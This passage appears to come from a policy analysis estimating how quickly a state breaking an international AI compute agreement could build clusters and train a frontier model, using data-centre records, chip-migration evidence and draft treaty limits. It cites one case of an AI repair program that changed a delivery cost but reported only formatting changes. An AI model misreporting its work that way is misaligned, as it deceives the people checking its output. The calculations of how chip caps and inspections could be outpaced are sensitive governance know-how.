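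A state could also get more computation from the same power supply by replacing inefficient chips with more efficient ones. The 170 MW that now runs 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger could run about 133,000 H200s if the building could house and cool them. A state limited by power gets the most computation by switching on its most efficient chips first.

On-site turbines avoid the delivery problem, but only up to a certain scale. These are the times at xAI's pace of 10 MW a day, with the 30–70% of extra capacity that the IEA recommends:

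| Chips to power | Load | Turbine capacity | Installation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100s | 0.7 GW | 0.9–1.2 GW | 91–119 days |
| 1,000,000 H100s | 1.4 GW | 1.8–2.4 GW | 182–238 days |
| Ten million H100-equivalents, as GB200s | 10 GW | 13–17 GW | 1,300–1,700 days |

A state that already had the turbines could therefore power the illustrative run within the 120 days allowed for cluster preparation, even if none of its chips were installed at the start. To power a 10 GW fleet soon enough to be useful, it would have to run several such projects at once, and it would probably struggle to get the turbines because manufacturers have backlogs.

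But the state with ten million H100-equivalents can train one model without powering them all. If it adds 10 MW of turbines a day and keeps 50% more capacity than the chips draw, it can switch on about 7,200 H100-equivalents of GB200s daily. The earlier example assumed 5,000 a day and finished the run on day 241. At 7,200 a day, on the same generous assumptions, the run would finish on about day 200. By then 1.4 million H100-equivalents would be running on 1.3 GW, and the other 8.6 million would still have no power.

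## How fast large clusters have been built since 2023

Besides electricity, a state with chips in crates needs buildings, cooling, a network and people to install everything. Commercial construction records are the best evidence of how long this takes. The largest American sites built from bare ground have usually taken at least 16 months to get a first building running, and about two years or more to reach the 500,000 H100-equivalents in the illustrative run. xAI, now part of SpaceX, got 100,000 chips running in an old factory in about four months. Anthropic took about four weeks to take over a cluster that was already running.

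### The stages from site to working cluster

1. Land and permits: the developer buys or leases a site, applies for permits and arranges a power supply.
2. Shell: builders clear the ground, lay foundations and put up walls and a roof.
3. Power and cooling: electricians and pipefitters install the substation, transformers, backup generators and chillers.
4. Racks: suppliers deliver the chips already mounted in racks, and technicians connect them to power and coolant.
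5. Network: technicians run fibre between the racks and configure the switches.
6. Burn-in tests: engineers run the chips at full load for a period so that weak parts fail before the real work starts.
7. First full-scale job: engineers start a run on the whole cluster and fix the faults that appear only when all the chips work together.

The first building at Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, took about 16 months from land clearing to full operation. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the start of land clearing to 31 May 2024. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that work on the structure began in September and that the first shell was complete in December. The first racks arrived in June 2025, and the building was fully running around 26 September. Preparing the ground and building the shell took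 about seven months; power, cooling and interior work took about six; and filling the building with roughly 50,000 chips took about three.

Several of these stages overlap. The racks arrived at Abilene while contractors were still finishing the interior, and technicians can wire and test one row while others install the next. Large sites also stagger their buildings. When Building 1 started running, Building 2 was unfinished, Building 3 had some of its chillers, and Building 4 had only a roof. The full-scale job has to come last because it needs every rack and the whole network.

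Epoch AI assumes that American sites first operate 150 days after the roof is finished, unless it has better evidence. This allows time for interior work, racks and the network. If the power or cooling is late, Epoch AI assumes a later date.

### Eight large sites

The table gives each site's computing capacity and IT power (the power for computing equipment alone) as of late 2026. The start date is when work was first visible on the ground. An asterisk marks a date that Epoch AI estimated without a company statement to confirm it.

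| Site (main companies) | H100-equivalents | IT power | Start | First operation | Full operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Tennessee (xAI) | 276,000 | 340 MW | Apr 2024 | Aug 2024* | Jul 2025 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (xAI) | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | Feb 2025 | Oct 2025* | expected 2027 |
| Abilene, Texas (Oracle, OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | May 2024 | Sep 2025 | Nov 2026* |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, Anthropic) | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | Feb 2024 | Jun 2025* | expected 2028 |
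| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | 770,000 | 676 MW | Apr 2022 | Sep 2025* | expected 2028 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft) | 769,000 | 636 MW | Apr 2023 | Oct 2025 | Jun 2026* |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | 446,000 | 369 MW | Jul 2023 | Apr 2026 | expected 2028 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Huawei) | 81,000 | 170 MW | Oct 2023 | Jun 2025* | expected 2028 |

The start dates are the most reliable because satellite images show land being cleared. The images don't show whether chips are running inside a building, so Epoch AI usually infers this from finished roofs, cooling equipment and how much construction is under way. These inferences can be wrong by months. Epoch AI once recorded that Prometheus had passed 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, but its *Meta Prometheus* now gives 419,000 for that month and 536,000 for the end of August, when infrared video from a drone showed heat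 coming from only some of the buildings.

Chip counts can be even less certain than dates. Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000 in November 2026 after revising its list of the chips inside, according to its *AI data centers updates*. Its power estimate for the site barely changed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts 80% of its power estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

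The next table converts the dates into days since the start of work. The last column matters most for the illustrative state, which needs 500,000 H100-equivalents for its run.

| Site | Days to first operation | Days to 500,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 109 | not reached |
| Colossus 2 | 233 | 402 |
| Abilene | 483 | 722 |
| New Carlisle | 500 | 773 |
| Horinger | 612 | not reached |
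| Fairwater Atlanta | 919 | 1,162 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 1,007 | not reached |
| Prometheus | 1,255 | 1,600 |

The four sites that started in 2024 or 2025 were all built faster than the four that started earlier. Builders may have improved, but part of the difference is a selection effect, because slower sites that started in 2025 are still under construction and so aren't in the table. Sites have clearly become larger. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened.

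### What the headline times leave out

The best-known figure is NVIDIA's (2024) 122 days for Colossus 1, which is roughly right for the work on site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the first visible work, a new road, to 24 April 2024 and reports 100,000 chips running on 2 September, 131 days later. Finke bases a proposed four-month notice period on the same kind of figure.

But xAI started with a factory that the appliance maker Electrolux had closed in 2020, which came with a 15 MW power supply, according to Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*. Contractors had first quoted 18 to 24 months for a data centre. xAI also took chips that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, as Fortune (2024) reported. The local chamber of commerce fast-tracked approvals, according to Converge Digest, and portable turbines made up for the missing grid power. The 122 days therefore exclude the time needed to build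 the shell and at least part of the wait for chips.

NVIDIA also reports that training began 19 days after the first rack arrived, but doesn't say how many chips were used. According to Epoch AI, only 25,000 chips were running on 11 August, three weeks before all 100,000 were, so training may have begun on only part of the cluster.

xAI then doubled the cluster to about 200,000 chips in roughly 92 days, on the company's account in Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*. Epoch AI dates the 200,000 to 17 February 2025, which is 168 days after the first 100,000. The company may have been counting until the chips were installed, and Epoch AI until they were in use.

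Building Colossus 1 quickly led to some lost capacity later. In autumn 2025, xAI was replacing the site's original chillers with cooling towers, and Epoch AI estimates that capacity fell from 276,000 to 209,000 H100-equivalents for about seven weeks. A similar loss across the illustrative fleet would delay the end of its run by about 12 days.

Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that xAI took six months to reach 200 MW at Colossus 2, compared with around 15 months for similar clusters built by other companies. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* shows that after six months the site had enough chillers for 200 MW, but the gas turbines next to them were not yet fully connected. The first 110,000 chips came online about six weeks later. Bisnow also reported that a gigawatt was possible three months after the first 200 MW, but the site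 reached 946 MW of IT power only in June 2026, about eight months after its first chips came online. xAI again started with an existing building, on a million-square-foot site that it bought in March 2025, according to Data Center Map.

Amazon's seven-month figure for New Carlisle leaves out the earlier land clearing. According to DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025), construction began in September 2024 and seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the land clearing to February 2024 and the seven buildings running to June 2025, more than 16 months later. DataCenterNews also calls the campus "fully operational" in October 2025, when only those seven of the 30 planned buildings were running.

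The end date can be just as unclear. Microsoft announced in April 2026 that its Wisconsin site was going live, but The Energy Mag's *Microsoft’s $3.3B Fairwater AI Data Center Goes Live Ahead of Schedule* (2026) noted that the company did not make clear whether the site was running any workloads yet. Microsoft confirmed full operation of the first data centre on 23 June, according to Oladimeji (2026). Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* uses the April date, so the 1,007 days in the table could be about ten weeks too short. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had forecast, only a few months ahead, that the site would go live in March.

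Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* confirms that the company's Atlanta site began operating in October 2025, the date also given in Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*.

The build time for Prometheus probably overstates how long Meta needed to build it. The cluster's first buildings date from April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so Meta may well have planned them as an ordinary data centre and been in no hurry.

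These times exclude finding the land, designing the site and ordering the equipment. Abilene's first building took 69 weeks from land clearing, while American buyers of power transformers waited an average of 128 weeks in 2025. Abilene's faster schedule was possible because the site already had a 200 MW substation, dating from 2022 and expanded in 2024.

### Redirecting, filling and building

A state that breaks out could face three quite different tasks, depending on where its chips are.

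The quickest way to get a large training cluster is to redirect one that is already running. Engineers have to stop the existing work, test the chips and network, and load the training software. The best public example is Anthropic's takeover of Colossus 1. Anthropic and SpaceX announced the deal on 6 May 2026 and said Anthropic would have more than 300 MW within the month. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic started using the site by 1 June, 26 days after the announcement. In its stock-market filing, SpaceX described capacity at both Colossus sites as "ramping in May and June" (quoted in Willison 2026), so the whole transfer may have taken up to eight weeks.

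That was a handover between companies, and no public record shows that Anthropic immediately ran one large training job on the chips. A company that already trains models on its own cluster could probably switch within days. A cluster designed only for serving users could take longer if its network is too slow for training. Contracts can also cause delays. Either side must give 90 days' notice to end the Anthropic agreement, though a government would presumably ignore that requirement.

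The second task is to fill a prepared hall, meaning one with power and cooling in place, with chips the state already has. Three records give an idea of the pace:

| Site | Chips added (H100-equivalents) | Time | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Building 1 | 127,000 | about 3 months | 1,400 |
| Colossus 1, August 2024 | 75,000 | 22 days | 3,400 |
| Colossus 2, April to June 2026 | 556,000 | 70 days | 7,900 |

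The Colossus rates are rough, because Epoch AI's dates are when chips started running, and technicians may have begun installing them earlier. But the rate of 5,000 a day assumed earlier for the state with ten million crated chips looks achievable for the fastest builder. At the three rates above, installing 500,000 H100-equivalents would take 354, 147 and 63 days. The Abilene rate is for a single building, so a state with enough crews could fill four such buildings at once in about three months. Three to five months seems reasonable, including burn-in tests. The illustrative case's 120 days of cluster preparation is within this range.

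The third task is to build from bare ground. At Abilene and New Carlisle, the first buildings were running after about 16 months, and each site reached 500,000 H100-equivalents after 24 to 25 months. xAI's two sites fall between the second and third tasks because the company already had a building but had to add most of the power and cooling.

Putting up a data centre's shell faster would not necessarily help much. At Prometheus, Meta put some of its chips in large aluminium-framed tents, which it calls "rapid deployment structures", according to Data Center Frontier's *Meta's Dual-Track Data Center Strategy*. The tents use prefabricated power and cooling modules and have no backup diesel generators (Data Centre Magazine, 2026). One had a roof within about 135 days of the start of land clearing. But it still needed its gas power plant, and Epoch AI estimates that it started running only at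 the end of November 2026, 412 days after the roof was finished.

If a state followed Abilene's schedule, it could start training on day 483 with 127,000 H100-equivalents and add more as buildings opened, up to 500,000. If adding chips didn't delay training, the run would finish on day 912, compared with day 1,011 if the state waited for all the chips before starting.

The next table adds the usual 289 days of training at full size and 30 days of finishing work. In the first row, the 90 days of pipeline preparation determine when training starts.

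| Task | Cluster preparation | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect a running cluster | days to 8 weeks | 409 days |
| Fill prepared halls | 3–5 months | 409–469 days |
| Convert an existing building, at Colossus 2's pace | 8 months to first chips, 13 to 500,000 | 627 days |
| Build from bare ground, at Abilene's pace | 16 months to first chips, 24 to 500,000 | 942 days |

The first row is based mostly on judgement, plus one partly observed case. The preparation times in the last two rows come from histories that give dates, but a state is unlikely to match the speed of Colossus 2. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) says SpaceX may be the fastest data centre builder in the world, ahead of its Chinese peers.

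### Whether a state would be faster or slower than a company

A government could remove some delays that companies have to accept. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* predicts difficulties with financing, equipment and local opposition at OpenAI's planned sites, and Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centres. A government could override such a ban and move electricians from every other large project to its own.

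Extra money would be of limited help in building faster. In Epoch AI's cost model, construction costs $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, excluding the chips. At that rate, housing 500,000 H100s, which need about 0.64 GW, would cost around $7.6 billion. The largest American sites have budgets well above that and still took one to three years to build.

Commercial records could also make construction look slower than it has to be, because companies sometimes finish a hall before they have chips to put in it. Building 4 at Horinger was structurally complete in February 2025, apart from some cooling towers, but Epoch AI did not consider it operational until May 2026. Huawei may have been short of chips or had no reason to hurry. Epoch AI finds that buildings at Horinger take about two years on average from the start of the shell to nearly full operation, compared with about one year for the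 first building at Abilene. Because of possible delays like the one at Building 4, this difference does not show that Chinese construction crews take twice as long.

A state that broke an agreement might lose the help of the companies that know how to build these clusters. NVIDIA and the server makers Dell and Supermicro helped xAI build Colossus 1. Without their engineers and spare parts, technicians would probably take longer to find and fix faults in the racks and network. A state with its own chip industry would depend less on foreign suppliers, but Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented.

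Experience affects how fast even a company with a strong record can build. In September 2026, SpaceX put a new team of rocket engineers in charge of its data centres, and The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion* suggests that their different approach could slow the company down. After years under an agreement that allowed no large new clusters, a state might have few people left who had built one.

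If a state were building from bare ground and already had the power equipment, emergency powers could plausibly save more time than losing suppliers would add. For a state with prepared halls, losing suppliers could add more time than emergency powers would save. Halving its 120 days of cluster preparation would shorten breakout by only 30 days, as in the earlier example, but if losing suppliers doubled the preparation time, breakout would take 120 days longer, or 559 days in all.

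## Data, software and staff: the steps that are not hardware

A team with a working cluster cannot start a training run until it has data, a model design and code that works on that many chips. The illustrative case allows 90 days for this preparation and 30 days for finishing work. Those figures look reasonable for an organisation that already trains large models. A state without such an organisation would probably need more than a year before it could start the run.

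### From raw data to a tested model

Most pretraining data starts as web pages. Staff remove duplicates and junk, then rank the rest by quality. The computing is quick. Scoring the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, a public dataset of web text from 2024, for educational value took about 6,000 H100-hours. At that rate, 5,000 H100s would take about ten hours to score the 129 trillion tokens that a dense target model needs. Finding that much text is harder, because FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens already draw on 96 snapshots of the public web. The state would have to add other languages, computer code, books and text written by existing models. Its staff would also have to work out which filters help, mostly by training small models on differently filtered data and comparing them.

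Reinforcement learning needs tasks instead of text. Each task consists of a problem, an environment (software in which the model can act) and a way to score the result. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Chinese model whose developers gradually added realistic faults to its training environments.

Checking AI-written training examples can take more effort than producing them. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes using a DeepSeek model to write 10,000 worked examples of planning problems such as routing and scheduling. One AI program repaired each example and a second reviewed the repair, rejecting 826. Running the examples' code eliminated another 293. In one case the first program had changed a delivery cost from 2 to 3 but reported only formatting changes. The team had earlier trained the model on unrepaired examples,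 which made it worse on two of four tests. Increasing the number of unrepaired examples from 10,000 to 50,000 did not fix this.

Developers seldom publish how long they spend preparing data or reinforcement-learning tasks. Some of this work can continue after the run starts. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a second phase of pretraining with more code, mathematics and reasoning than the first, and a state could prepare the data for such a phase while the first one ran. If pretraining took 80% of the illustrative run, the state would have 231 days from the start of the run to finish preparing its reinforcement-learning tasks.

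The design has to come earlier. Developers choose it by extrapolating from scaling experiments. For Llama 3, Meta used trial runs of up to 10^22 FLOP to plan a run 3,800 times larger, at 3.8×10^25 FLOP. At the same ratio, the largest trial for the illustrative target would take 1.3×10^24 FLOP, or about eight days on 5,000 H100s at 40% utilization. Erben and colleagues give two to six weeks for scaling experiments, which would allow several trials of that size in sequence.

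Small trials do not reveal every problem. In a discussion that OpenAI published in April 2025, staff said they had begun work on GPT-4.5 about two years earlier, when they knew a large new cluster was coming. They used some of that time for large rehearsal runs to test the features they wanted. They still started the main run with unexplained faults, several of which came from one rarely triggered bug in a routine that adds up numbers. A state might skip most rehearsals, but it would then be more likely to find such bugs during the main run.

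Post-training can be short if the tasks are ready. DeepSeek's published figures for its V3 model of December 2024 imply about 54 days of pretraining on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, two and a half days to adapt the model to long texts, and less than three hours of post-training. DeepSeek later ran reinforcement learning on 512 chips for about 80 hours to turn V3 into R1, a reasoning model. An earlier 198-hour experiment had supplied some of the method. More recent models probably need much longer post-training, because reinforcement learning now takes a larger share of training.

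Human work can lengthen post-training. Meta post-trained Llama 3 in six rounds and collected new human judgements of the model's answers in each. A state could rehearse the procedure on checkpoints from the unfinished main run, but the last round and the final tests cannot start until the weights are finished.

| Stage | Evidence on duration | When a state could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting and filtering data | Hours of computing; staff time rarely published | Before breakout; later data during the run |
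| Building reinforcement-learning tasks | Rarely published | Before breakout or during pretraining |
| Design and trial runs | 1–3 months, including 2–6 weeks of trials | Before breakout if the trials fit under the cap; otherwise during cluster preparation |
| Training code | Months or more on unfamiliar chips | Mostly before the cluster is ready; the last faults appear at full scale |
| Main run | 22 days (Beam) to 90–165 days (GPT-4.5) | Once the cluster works |
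| Post-training and testing | 6 weeks to 7 months | After pretraining, apart from rehearsals |

### From a working cluster to a finished model

The last row of the table is based on two cases with known dates. xAI had 100,000 chips running at Colossus 1 on 2 September 2024. Elon Musk announced the end of pretraining for Grok 3 in early January 2025, and xAI released the model on 17 February. The release came 168 days after the cluster was running and about six weeks after pretraining ended. OpenAI took longer to release GPT-4 after training, which finished in August 2022. The model came out in March 2023, and OpenAI spent much of those seven months on safety testing and adjustments.

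Both gaps include chip time for post-training, so they can't be compared directly with the 30 days of finishing work in the illustrative case. If post-training took 20% of the illustrative run, or 58 days, the state would need 88 days from the end of pretraining to a finished model, including the finishing work. This is about twice as long as Grok 3 took and less than half as long as GPT-4 took. If finishing work alone took seven months, breakout would take about 620 days instead of 439. A government that wanted the model for its own use could skip much of the testing that a company does before selling to the public, but it would still need to check whether the model worked.

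A developer can also finish a training run and get a poor model. Meta announced a very large Llama 4 model, Behemoth, in April 2025. In July, The New York Times reported that Meta had finished training it but had delayed its release because of poor internal results. Reflection had a milder setback when it relaunched the last fifth of Beam's training steps, because it kept the work it had already done. DeepSeek reported that it never had to return V3 to an earlier checkpoint. Training is probably less reliable than published histories suggest, because companies have little reason to describe runs they gave up.

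### Moving a run from Nvidia to Huawei chips

Code written for one type of chip may run badly on another, or not at all. Researchers usually write models in PyTorch, a free programming framework that by default passes each operation to CUDA, Nvidia's software for its chips. Huawei's equivalent of CUDA is CANN. ChinaTalk's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* describes an adapter, torch_npu, that connects PyTorch to Huawei's Ascend chips, so that in principle a developer can keep most of the model's code.

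Large models rely on kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on one type of chip. Engineers have to rewrite the kernels they had tuned for CUDA and divide the model differently to suit the new chips' memory and network. Then they train the same small model on both platforms to check that the results agree.

*SLAI T-Rex* shows how much this can matter. It describes adapting DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, for post-training on Huawei's Ascend 910C. In one training step, communication took 52% of the chips' working time. The step also launched more than 200,000 kernels, over half of which finished in less than 20 microseconds, and much of the time went on moving data between kernels. One kernel, for DeepSeek's unusual attention method, took 17% of computation time. Dividing the model differently, merging small kernels and tuning large ones raised MFU from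 11.67% to 34.22%.

If those figures held for the whole illustrative run, it would take 992 days with the untuned code and 338 days with the tuned code, so the tuning would be worth doing even if it took six months. But the state should start training with the untuned code in the meantime. If it switched to the tuned code after 180 days, the run would end on day 457, compared with day 518 if it tuned first. The earlier date assumes that engineers could replace the code mid-run without disturbing the training, and attempting that is risky.

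According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

Huawei, however, had already pretrained large models on its own chips. It trained Pangu Ultra on 13.2 trillion tokens, using about 1.1×10^25 FLOP. If the chips had the 910B3's rated speed, the reported MFU implies a run of about three months. The illustrative target requires roughly 470 times as much compute. Huawei could design its model around the chip and had the people who wrote CANN, which may explain why it succeeded where DeepSeek failed. Zyphra, a small American company, similarly did all the pretraining and fine-tuning of ZAYA1-8B on AMD processors and networking, but that model is much smaller than Pangu Ultra.

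Outside Huawei, the move to Ascend advanced during 2026. In June, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that a team including Huawei had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend chips. But that same month Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, knew of no top Chinese model that its developer had pretrained on domestic chips. On 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its software libraries, including those for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between experts. On 1 December it published DeepInfer (Chu, 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*), which serves models on Ascend but does not help with training.

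Analysts disagree about how mature Huawei's software is. In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI judges CANN to be years behind CUDA and notes that Chinese laboratories still use Nvidia chips when they can get them. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) calls the Huawei ecosystem "already mature and well developed" and predicts that DeepSeek will rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. Its evidence is measurements of the Ascend 950PR and code that DeepSeek released after Epoch AI's analysis. A large pretraining run needs good kernels, but they do not show that tens of thousands of chips can work together for months. DeepSeek's next model, V5, should be a better test, because the company plans to train it mainly on Ascend 950s in 2027, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026).

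Newer Huawei chips may be easier to adopt. In testimony to a US congressional committee, Chan (2026) described the 950PR as a shift towards a more CUDA-compatible design. A state limited to its existing stock would benefit only if it had bought these chips before breakout.

A state with both brands could avoid the problem by training on Nvidia chips and using Huawei's to serve users. On the earlier estimates, China had about 815,000 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips at the end of 2025, not counting the slow H20s. That is more than the illustrative run needs, but most of these chips were smuggled and may be in groups too small to be useful. A state that had to train on unfamiliar chips might need an extra 3 to 12 months to prepare. That range is a judgement, since neither DeepSeek nor Huawei has published how long a complete move takes.

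### Three states with the same chips

The first case is a state whose laboratory has been training models up to a cap of 10^26 FLOP. Its data, code and staff are in regular use, and it can run trials up to the cap. The target requires 50 times the compute of its last model, a much smaller extrapolation than the 3,800-fold one Meta made for Llama 3. The laboratory lacks experience of running half a million chips at once. A month of pipeline preparation seems plausible.

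A second state trained large models before the agreement, but its teams have been idle for years. It may still have its old data and code, but the code might not work with current software, and many of the people who understood it will have left. It would not need to bring them all back. In the GPT-4.5 discussion, OpenAI staff guessed that five to ten people could retrain GPT-4 using what the company had since learned. But training a model larger than any before is much harder than repeating a known recipe, so six months seems more likely than one month.

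The third state has never trained a large model. xAI, which also started from nothing, is a useful comparison. Musk announced the company in July 2023, and Colossus 1 was running about 14 months later. During that time xAI gained practice by training two smaller generations of Grok. It released Grok 3 about 19 months after the announcement. But its founders came from laboratories such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it could recruit more people with similar experience. A state that had just broken an agreement might struggle to hire anyone from abroad, so 18 months of preparation is a reasonable central guess.

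Each breakout time in the table includes 289 days of training and 30 days of finishing work. All the preparation times are judgements based on the cases above.

| State | Pipeline preparation | Breakout if the cluster is ready on day 120 | Breakout if it is ready on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory training up to the cap | 30 days (14–60) | 439 days | 349 days (349–379) |
| Teams idle for years | 180 days (120–270) | 499 days (439–589) | 499 days (439–589) |
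| No experience of large models | 540 days (365–900) | 859 days (684–1,219) | 859 days (684–1,219) |

Only the first state gains from having its cluster ready early, because in the other two the chips would sit idle until the software was ready. Assuming the same finishing time for all three is also optimistic for the third state, because its staff would be post-training a frontier model for the first time.

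An agreement could therefore lengthen breakout by restricting what laboratories do while it is in force, as well as by reducing the number of chips. Moving a state from the first row to the second would add 60 days if its cluster took 120 days to prepare, and 150 days if the cluster was ready on day 30. Such a restriction would be hard to enforce, because the state could keep a small team practising on chips it was allowed to run.

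### How much AI agents shorten the work

Preparing a pipeline mostly involves writing code, running experiments and checking data, all of which AI agents now do. The histories behind the table mostly date from 2023 to 2025, when agents could do much less of this work.

The most detailed evidence on how much AI speeds up AI development is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate rests largely on Anthropic's own capability index, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other analyses of the benchmarks gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the result to 1.4. METR was very unsure how much of the acceleration was due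 to AI, but it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic was more cautious in its public statement in August, saying that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, so the two organisations disagreed more about wording than about the size of the speedup. Staff surveys would not settle the matter. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their own work.

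In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's position became less clear a month later, when Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

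The difference between the two companies may be partly real and partly a result of how their progress was measured. At both companies, the amount of code AI writes is a poor guide to progress. Anthropic says its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI, but its models have improved only about twice as fast. Waiting for experiments to finish and deciding which ones to run also slow progress.

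*SLAI T-Rex* offers more direct evidence for a state moving to Huawei's Ascend chips. The team built an AI agent to tune Ascend kernels. The agent made one simple normalisation kernel 11.9 times as fast, but improved the difficult sparse-attention kernels by only 9% to 24%. The team notes that current models have learned from a great deal of public CUDA code, while Ascend code is much rarer, which is one reason to expect AI to help less on Ascend than on Nvidia chips.

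Suppose that staff work makes up two-thirds of pipeline preparation in each state and AI halves the time it takes, while the remaining third, waiting for experiments, takes as long as before. These proportions are also judgements. If the cluster takes 120 days, the first state saves no time. The second state's preparation falls from 180 days to 120, which reduces its breakout from 499 days to 439. The third state's preparation falls from 540 days to 360, which reduces its breakout from 859 days to 679. Even if AI did all the staff work instantly, the third state would need 499 days.

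The third state would be the most likely to lack good AI agents of its own, and foreign companies could cut off its access to theirs. Chan notes that many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so the state could still download an open model and run agents on the half of its chips not used for training.

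## What the published estimates say and what each one measures

Published estimates of breakout, and of delays that resemble it, range from about a day to almost two thousand years, mostly because they measure different things, such as the time to train a model on a handful of chips, to build a data centre or to catch up with a rival. None of the estimates below covers the whole period from a state's decision to a finished model with a fixed stock of chips, but several can be restated with the run-time formula.

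### Sixteen chips outside a monitored facility

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. The two limits are meant to work together, so the authors calculate how long 16 H100s would take to reach the ceiling. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 is rated at about 1.98×10^15 FLOP per second, and 50% utilization:

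16 × 1.98×10^15 × 0.5 = 1.58×10^16 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ (1.58×10^16) = 6.3×10^7 seconds, or two years

At the illustrative 40% of the 16-bit speed, the same run would take about five years. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that a two-year run would be longer than any before it and might be detected.

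The draft sets a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the agreement. Sixteen H100s would reach that in 73 days on the same assumptions, if the model fitted in their memory.

A reader of the proposal thought its limit of 16 chips was too strict. The reader calculated that 16 H100s at 50% utilization would need 1,981 years to do 5×10^26 FLOP, the size of the largest training run then known. This is about a thousand times the proposal's estimate of two years, because the reader assumed a training run 500 times larger and used the H100's 16-bit speed, which is half its 8-bit speed.

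The reader suggested allowing 64 H100s instead. If better methods cut the computation needed tenfold, a group with that many would take about 50 years to match the frontier. But the saving could soon exceed tenfold. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and thinks the recent trend is faster. At threefold a year, a tenfold saving takes just over two years. Someone with 16 H100s could wait seven years for better methods and then do the equivalent of the 1,981-year run in 11 months. They would still need enough memory for the model, and another commenter doubted they would have it.

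This is why the draft also restricts research into training methods. Scher and colleagues warn that without that restriction, the smallest cluster that inspectors had to monitor would shrink to a third of its size each year, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous.

The two-year figure also depends on each group of 16 chips working alone. A hundred groups working together perfectly would reach the ceiling in about a week. The draft therefore counts chips as one group if they share a job or have fast enough links, and it restricts research into training across scattered sites.

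Neither the two-year nor the 1,981-year figure measures an open breakout, in which a state would openly break the agreement and use the chips in its monitored data centres. The illustrative state's half a million chips could do 10^24 FLOP in 83 minutes. The draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. If the governing council calls for an inspection, the state has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. These steps are too slow to keep the state below the ceiling, but they take far less time than the 289 days it would need for 5×10^27 FLOP.

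The same authors' estimate of a decade or more for a country rebuilding a dismantled chip industry is a judgement. It can't be calculated with the run-time formula, because the country would start with no chips.

### Catching up with a paused rival

Gan asks how soon a country that secretly restarts its AI programme could match a rival that is still paused. Gan's model measures capability on an index where 0 is an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and 1 is an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The model includes no chip counts or FLOP target.

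The follower starts six months behind. It advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader, which closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. At first, copying contributes 4.4 times as much as its own research. If the speed of its own research stayed constant, the catch-up time would be:

ln(1 + copying ÷ own research) ÷ share of the gap closed by copying each month

ln(1 + 4.4) ÷ 0.106 = 15.9 months

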